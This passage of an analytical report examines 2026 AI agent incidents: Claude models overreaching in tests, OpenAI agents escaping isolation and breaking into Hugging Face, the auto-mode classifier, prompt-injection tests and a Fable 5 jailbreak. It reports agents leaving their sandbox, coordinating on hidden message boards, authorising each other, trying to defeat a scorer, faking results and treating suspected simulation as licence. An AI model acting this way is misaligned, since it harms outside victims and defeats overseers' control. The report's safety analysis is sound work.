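| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the security test, and its successors did much better. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement looks more like a recovery from one bad model than steady progress. The sandbox results improved fairly steadily, and they also show that this kind of overreach is not limited to security work. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely.

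Replays of the original transcripts also gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% of replays. When Anthropic put Opus 5 in the research model's position, just before that model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Mythos 5.1 held back in about three-quarters of replays from that point.

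The percentages in the table are not estimates of how often these models would cause harm in ordinary use. Another model ran each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Simulated tests also can't fully avoid the problem that a model may realise they are simulated. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 believed the whole environment was simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but believed the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

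A model that causes harm only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it cannot tell simulations from reality, and Mythos 5 could not do this in the PyPI incident. Anthropic also finds it worrying when any model treats a simulation as permission for aggressive actions. The newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do something severely harmful.

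## How the severity of harm grows with capability

Each Claude model that broke into an outside organisation during Anthropic's tests worked alone. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked one company together and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Skill partly explains the difference, but so do the number of agents, the time they had and the systems they could reach.

### What makes one incident worse than another

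Suppose the agent that checks the clinics' booking software leaves its sandbox and starts moving through the company's network. The harm depends on how many systems it can reach, how long it keeps trying when blocked, how fast it acts and whether other agents help it. It also depends on how soon somebody notices and whether the company can undo the damage.

Several of these factors multiply. If the agent enters one server an hour and an engineer notices after eight hours, the company has eight servers to clean. An agent that works twice as fast and goes unnoticed for twice as long enters 32. Four such agents enter 128, if the company has that many.

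The expected-harm formula covered single actions, so it treated detection separately from severity. A break-in can last for days and do more harm every hour, so the severity of a whole incident depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed.

| Part of severity | Effect of more skill | Effect of permissions and set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in reach | Opens systems the agent has no access to | Decide what it can enter without breaking in |
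| Persistence | Gives a blocked agent more to try | Limits on time and computing power end the run |
| Speed | Fewer failed attempts | Required approvals slow the agent down |
| Combined work | Agents can divide a job and build on each other's findings | Decide how many agents run at once and what they share |
| Time to notice | May help the agent avoid monitors | Decide which monitors run and who responds |
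| Chance of undoing it | Little direct effect | Depends on backups and on rights to change or delete |

An agent's skill probably matters most for its reach. Whether the company can undo the damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions, since an agent needs almost no skill to delete a database if its account allows it. Persistence depends on training as well as skill, because a developer can train a weak model to keep trying or a strong one to stop.

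### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, as developers usually do in such tests. It did not mean to test the security of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

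According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation.

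OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents got past the isolation. They also turned a shared service into a message board. The first signs of this appeared about two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team sees such access and the messages |
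| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym runs, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop them |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and staff discover that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes security tests after rebuilding the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
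| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had traced it in June. OpenAI says some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

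Hugging Face noticed the agents before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring. Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July, two days after they first ran code on its servers. OpenAI's decisive alert came six days later.

By then the agents had full control of at least one of the 41 servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, and had downloaded four private code repositories, some internal data and many login details. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected machines). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour. The agents also used four accounts that belonged to people on four other online services.

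Inside OpenAI, agents took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including the keys and passwords that programs use to log in to other systems. Agents running a different research model contributed to this when they found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Work that agents share can therefore add to the harm even after those agents have stopped.

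Hugging Face repaired much of the damage by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen login details, and it found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It could not undo the copying of private data, some of which the agents had placed in public datasets. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, began rebuilding the cluster and locked away the research model. It reports no effect on customer data or products. OpenAI also paused some training, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company had delayed its upcoming Astra model.

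### Impossible tasks, persistence and shared work

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of them may have no solution, since ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

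The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. They were more likely to find the message board and join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Training probably encouraged this. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and that some earned rewards by cheating.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some passed their notes to others before their own runs ended. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, but it could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

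None of this improved the agents' scores. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

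METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour for joining. Information about the scorer, or access to it, came up in 97 cases, solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and helping other agents in 21. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the attackers, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. This changes the explanation in OpenAI's (2026) first statement, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test solutions.

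Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that it was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The Claude models had been reckless in a similar way, but here agents also accepted permission from one another. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as deceptive, and the first dropped it. A few agents refused to take part in the attack.

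The figures on motives are rough. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. Agents had faked command results in at least 7% of the transcripts, although every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

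### Does greater skill explain the greater harm?

The Claude break-ins used basic techniques, while OpenAI's agents found and combined vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about. The OpenAI agents also got much further into their target. This fits the claim that more skilled models can do more severe harm, but the incidents differed in too many other ways to prove it.

The Claude models, by contrast, were already connected to the internet, so they needed no skill to reach outside systems, and even basic techniques did lasting harm. Counting the servers affected does not measure how badly individuals were harmed. Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account, which may have been worse for that person than anything the attack on Hugging Face did to most of its users.

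The number of agents differed too. Suppose an agent working alone has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a system. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. The real gain is smaller, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. But an agent that succeeds can tell all the others how it did so. In July, for example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating what agents using the research model had already worked out. It tried to get broader access from there but failed.

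A better test would keep the model the same and change its surroundings. OpenAI did something close to this after the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers' versions use. The experiments measured how often models attack, not how much harm they do, but they show that a model with the skill to attack does not always use it.

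On this evidence, how bad an incident could become probably depends most on the model's skill, and how much of that harm occurs probably depends most on permissions, monitoring and the number of agents.

Break-ins have involved more than one developer's models and test set-up. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta and Anthropic both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Google later confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems in tests, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Gemini had hacked three companies.

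### Gradual growth or sudden jumps

Severity can jump even when skill improves gradually, because a break-in often takes many steps and fails if any one of them does. If an attack has ten steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 11% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 95%, in 60%. Going from 80% to 95% looks like a modest improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the full attack more than five times as likely to work.

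The agent's final gains can also come all at once. A stolen administrator's password may open every machine in a cluster, extending the agent's reach from one machine to hundreds without any further gain in skill. The attack on Hugging Face had jumps of this kind. After one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, the share of agents taking part rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%.

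Average harm over many incidents might still rise smoothly, because some organisations are harder to break into than others. As models improve, they would get into a few more organisations each month, so total harm would grow steadily even if each victim suffered a sudden loss. That total would do little to help a company judge its own risk.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. If severity rises in jumps, Cotra's worry is reasonable, because the next serious incident could be much worse than this one.

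### What would limit the damage

Luck helped limit the harm in July. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs.

The agents' narrow aim also helped limit the harm, since they were trying to pass a test and had little reason to destroy anything. One obtained a key that could have restarted or deleted machines at Hugging Face, but held back because of the ethical risk. A criminal directing similar agents might want to cause that damage. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and in more sophisticated ways than its own agents did.

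The way people build and run their systems can limit harm more dependably. A stolen password is less useful if it opens only one machine or soon expires. A backup that no network can reach survives no matter how skilled the agent is. A sandbox is less dependable, since OpenAI had tested its own before the incident and the agents still got out.

A fast response also limits harm, provided someone has the authority to stop the work. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the pace of the July attack, agents would take about 80 actions in that time. A rule like this might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff found the cause of an alert and let the tests continue.

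### When one loss outweighs all the others

Nobody has published the full cost of the Hugging Face incident. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That figure is for future security, so it is a poor measure of what the attack cost.

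Even with good cost figures, an average could mislead. Suppose 99 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million. The total is $10.99 million, the mean is $109,900, and the median is $10,000. The median matches what nearly every victim loses but does not reflect the one incident that accounts for 91% of the total. The mean includes that incident, but it is about 11 times the typical loss and about 1/90 of the largest.

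Counting incidents would also be misleading, because a safeguard that prevents 90 of the small ones reduces the total cost by only 8%, while one that prevents just the large one reduces it by 91%.

Now suppose a researcher knows about only ten of the 100 incidents, chosen at random. Any such sample will give the wrong average. There is a 90% chance that it leaves out the large incident, in which case the estimate is $10,000. If it includes the large incident, the estimate is $1,009,000, about nine times the true average.

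Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have confirmed roughly ten break-ins, depending on how they are counted. None was catastrophic, but that is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Even if a quarter of such incidents were catastrophic, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten, and ten cases are far too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand risk.

The known incidents are also not a random sample. All of them happened in tests, and several came to light only because developers searched their records after OpenAI's disclosure. The sample leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed, which may include some where the agent was best at avoiding detection. The large number of agents that attacked Hugging Face does not correct for this. Most of them used the same model, took the same test and copied one another, so for estimating risk they are much closer to one case than to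 700.

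## How commercial pressure shapes permissions and autonomy

A company that uses an agent decides what the agent is allowed to access and how closely to monitor it. If the company decides badly, much of the damage may fall on other people. For example, suppose a company that handles bookings for clinics uses an agent to check its code more cheaply, and patient records leak as a result. The company would lose some customers, but the leak would also violate the privacy of the patients, who gained little from the cheaper check.

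### The argument

The case that commercial pressure makes agents more dangerous has four premises:

1. An agent earns more for its operator, the company that runs it, when it has wide permissions and few interruptions.
2. A long record of good conduct makes supervision look like a waste of money.
3. Outsiders bear part of the harm when something goes wrong.
4. Rivals offer agents with more freedom.

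If all four are true, operators will tend to give agents more freedom than is best for everyone affected. Higher earnings and a good record explain why agents get more freedom, which may be a good thing if their conduct justifies it. The freedom becomes excessive when the operator ignores the harm that falls on others. Competition makes it hard for a cautious company to keep tighter limits, so its good intentions may not be enough.

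Suppose leaving the booking company's agent unattended saves $50 of an engineer's time per task and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million in harm. The expected loss is $100 per task. If the company would bear 20% of the harm, its own expected loss is $20, which is less than the $50 it saves.

| Per task | Operator | Everyone, including the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | $50 | $50 |
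| Expected loss | $20 | $100 |
| Result | $30 gain | $50 loss |

The company therefore profits from a choice whose total harm exceeds its savings, even if everyone there is honest and careful. It would choose differently if it had to bear more than half of the harm.

A safer agent would also change the result. The company gains from running the agent unattended once the chance of disaster falls below 1 in 40,000. Counting everyone's losses, the chance has to fall below 1 in 200,000, so the company could gain from an agent that is still too dangerous for patients.

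Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake, because a good record is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare, expensive ones. At 1,000 tasks a year, the company has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. Even those 10,000 clean tasks would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 3,300 per task, which is 30 times the risk assumed here.

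### What users do as they gain trust

The best data on users' habits come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. The typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so improved model capability is probably not the whole explanation.

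Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving actions in advance. That can work well for a bad file edit, but it does little to stop an action that causes damage within a second.

Some of the extra freedom may be overdue. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Less reassuringly, among customers who build their own products on Claude, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones such as searching for zero-days.

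Anthropic's staff loosened their supervision of Mythos Preview in the same way. The system card gives the model's reliability as the reason, so any role for commercial pressure is an inference. But Anthropic urged its partners to be cautious about running the model unmonitored where it could cause significant harm, even though autonomy made it more useful. Anthropic had automated monitors for its own use, so its looser supervision did not fully contradict this advice.

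### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this prevented users from starting a large task and leaving it to run. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Many users chose to switch the checks off entirely.

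A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who left the checks on accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users have stopped reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they examine plans more carefully than repeated small requests.

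Anthropic tested users' attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the research company running the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may do better.

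A request for approval also doesn't guarantee that a person answers it. Anthropic describes an early version of Mythos Preview that started a second agent and wrote a script to approve that agent's requests.

Auto mode replaces many of these approvals with an automatic check. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision that favours blocking. If the result is to block, the classifier checks the action again using written reasoning. In a test on real work by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If no person is available, the session ends.

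The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The Mythos 5 break-in supports this design because Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the model's actions when its input didn't include the model's reasoning.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, missing 17%, or about nine. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to tidy up a code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. OpenAI found that its similar system would have flagged many of its agents' dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack, but the system was not running in those tests.

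Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in late October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also says the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

The change also has a commercial benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This is the most direct published evidence that fewer interruptions increase output, but Anthropic sells the product, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

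### When supervision pays for itself

The $50 example assumed that an engineer's supervision would prevent all the harm. Suppose instead that engineers who click through requests catch 13.6% of harmful actions, while an automatic check catches 89% and costs $1 per task.

| Per task | Cost of supervision | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Total cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $20.00 |
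| Clicking through requests | $50 | $86.40 | $136.40 | $67.28 |
| Automatic check | $1 | $11.00 | $12.00 | $3.20 |

On these numbers, inattentive approval is worse than no supervision, because it costs $50 and prevents only $13.60 of harm. The automatic check is best for both the company and everyone else, so commercial pressure favours safety here. Developers can strengthen that effect by making the check cheaper, as Anthropic did in August when it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for it.

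The benefit disappears if the company uses the check to justify widening the agent's permissions. Suppose it lets the agent into systems where a disaster would cost $100 million. Even with the check, the expected harm is now $110 per task, more than the unattended agent caused before. The company's own cost is only $23, so it still gains. It is also unknown whether a classifier catches rare, very expensive mistakes as often as it catches mistakes in a test.

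### Consumer agents and the Binance theft

Consumer agents depend even more on wide permissions, because an assistant can't answer email without access to the user's inbox. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. They compete with Meta's Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, CNA reported in October.

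The booking company has engineers who can set an agent's permissions, but most people who connect a bank card to an assistant have nobody to ask for help with this. They also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message to make the agent work for the attacker instead of its user.

In July, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents that could also use a browser resisted attacks. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automatic review on, and 19.03% of the time with full access and no review. OpenAI updated its review system shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test did not cover Dots or Muse. Even low success rates matter for products of this size. If 10 million agents each met one attack and one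 attack in 1,000 succeeded, 10,000 people would be affected.

Attackers can also target a company's internal tools. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element of the attack, since the other steps needed no AI.

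The hijacking was misuse by outsiders and is only weak evidence about commercial pressure. Even a tool with modest permissions can help a patient attacker, so the incident alone doesn't show that Binance gave the tool too much access to save money.

### How much of the harm falls on outsiders

The incidents of 2026 show that outsiders bear some of the harm, but the 20% in the example is invented, and nobody has published a real figure. OpenAI bore some of the cost of the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of its investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Hugging Face had to make its own repairs after a test it had never agreed to.

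The law may not shift those costs back. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins said the law on AI-enabled hacking is still unclear, because the offence depends on knowingly hacking a site and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A lawsuit for damages might depend less on intent, but the victim would have to bring it and prove its losses.

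### Evidence of competition

Developers say openly that competition affects safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, a warning that covers his own company. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and explained the decision in terms of what happens when one developer pauses.

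These statements concern how fast companies build models. There is much less evidence that customers leave a developer because its agents ask for permission too often. Competition over permissions is clearest within a single product, where users who tire of permission requests can turn them off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

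### Evidence against the argument

Developers have also given up speed and revenue for safety. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. All of this happened before the public knew of any break-in, so fear of bad publicity doesn't fully explain it.

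After its incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published the post in August. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. A company that cared only about speed would not devote that much computing power to monitoring.

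The delays were fairly short, and OpenAI was selling an Astra model by mid-November. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressures. He also thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause, so competition for staff can favour caution.

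Business customers push developers to offer both more control over agents and more autonomy for them. Anthropic first left auto mode optional for large organisations, to give their administrators time to review it. But it advertises the mode with examples of companies that let agents work overnight and collect the results in the morning. Developers also compete on security, as Anthropic did when it published its prompt-injection results beside OpenAI's.

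Reputation seems to be a weaker restraint. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, less than four months after the company disclosed the break-ins. The break-ins clearly did not deter investors, though the share price might have been higher without them.

| Pressure | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| More output from fewer interruptions | Auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes | That auto mode causes the difference |
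| Less supervision after good conduct | Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview; experienced users approve more automatically | That saving money is the main motive |
| Harm to outsiders | Break-ins at companies that had no part in the tests | How much of the harm operators pay for |
| Rivals offering more freedom | Developers cite competition when they discuss pauses | That customers choose agents with fewer limits |
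| Pressure towards caution | A withheld model, paused training, engineers moved to security | That this would survive tougher competition |

### Would rules change the incentive?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November that fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation.

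A fine of that size would not change the decision in the $50 example. Even if the operator paid $1 million after every disaster, its expected loss would rise only from $20 to $30 per task. The fine would have to exceed $3 million for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. RAISE also penalizes developers for breaking its rules, not for the harm itself, and the booking company is not a frontier developer.

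Incident reports could still help by making incidents more damaging to a developer's reputation and by showing customers which agents need closer supervision, but only if companies file them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, possibly because the scope of the European duty is unclear. Amodei supported SB 53 and RAISE as transparency laws but now wants binding rules modelled on how the US aviation regulator treats aircraft.

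Other proposals would slow all the competitors together. In an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the developers to negotiate a framework that third parties can verify. No company would fall behind by waiting if all of them waited. But such an agreement would not change outsiders' share of the harm, and companies that all move at the same pace could still give their agents too much freedom.

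*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines principles for a US law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause and an international agreement (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

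David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in December. In October he had criticised a bill written by Anthropic that classes a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His complaint about the threshold is reasonable, and Congress could raise the threshold. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the bill closely, but it doesn't show that the pressure on operators isn't real.

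*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. The European Union's strict liability rules, under which a victim does not have to prove that the maker was at fault, start on 9 December. In the example, liability for more than half of the harm would give the company a reason to supervise its agent, and the company could choose the cheapest way that works.

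Liability also has limits. A company with $1 million in assets can't pay for $10 million in harm, and victims may never learn whose agent was responsible. Product liability usually falls on the maker, so it would give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to ship safer default settings, but the booking company might pay nothing for switching them off.

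## Who should have access to the strongest security skills

Before liability or incident reports can matter, a developer has to decide who may use a model at all. There are four main options.

| Option | Example | Who can use the skill | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Anthropic's Model 2 | The developer's own staff | Any help for outside defenders |
| Give access to vetted defenders | Mythos Preview | Approved organisations | Help for defenders who lack approval |
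| Release it with cyber safeguards | Fable 5 | Everyone, for work the filters allow | Some legitimate security work, and certainty that no attacker gets through |
| Publish the weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with suitable hardware | All control over users and safeguards |

A developer can reverse the first three choices but not the last, which is to release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists real benefits of these models. The clinics' booking company could run one on its own machines, adapt it, and use it to check the company's code without sending anything to an outside firm. But anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

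### Project Glasswing

In April Anthropic chose the second option for Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Fixing widely used software also protects people who never use the model, so a small group of users could in principle help billions.

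By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered serious. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure deadline.

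On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, to Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In its May update, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

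### The export controls of June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Vetted defenders also lost Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

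The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass safeguards, for Fable 5. The jailbroken model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full security capabilities. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. A senior official told the outlet that Anthropic had not taken seriously the government's request to fix the problem. A source close to the company said Anthropic had never refused to do so, and that officials had asked it, without giving details, to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

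Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

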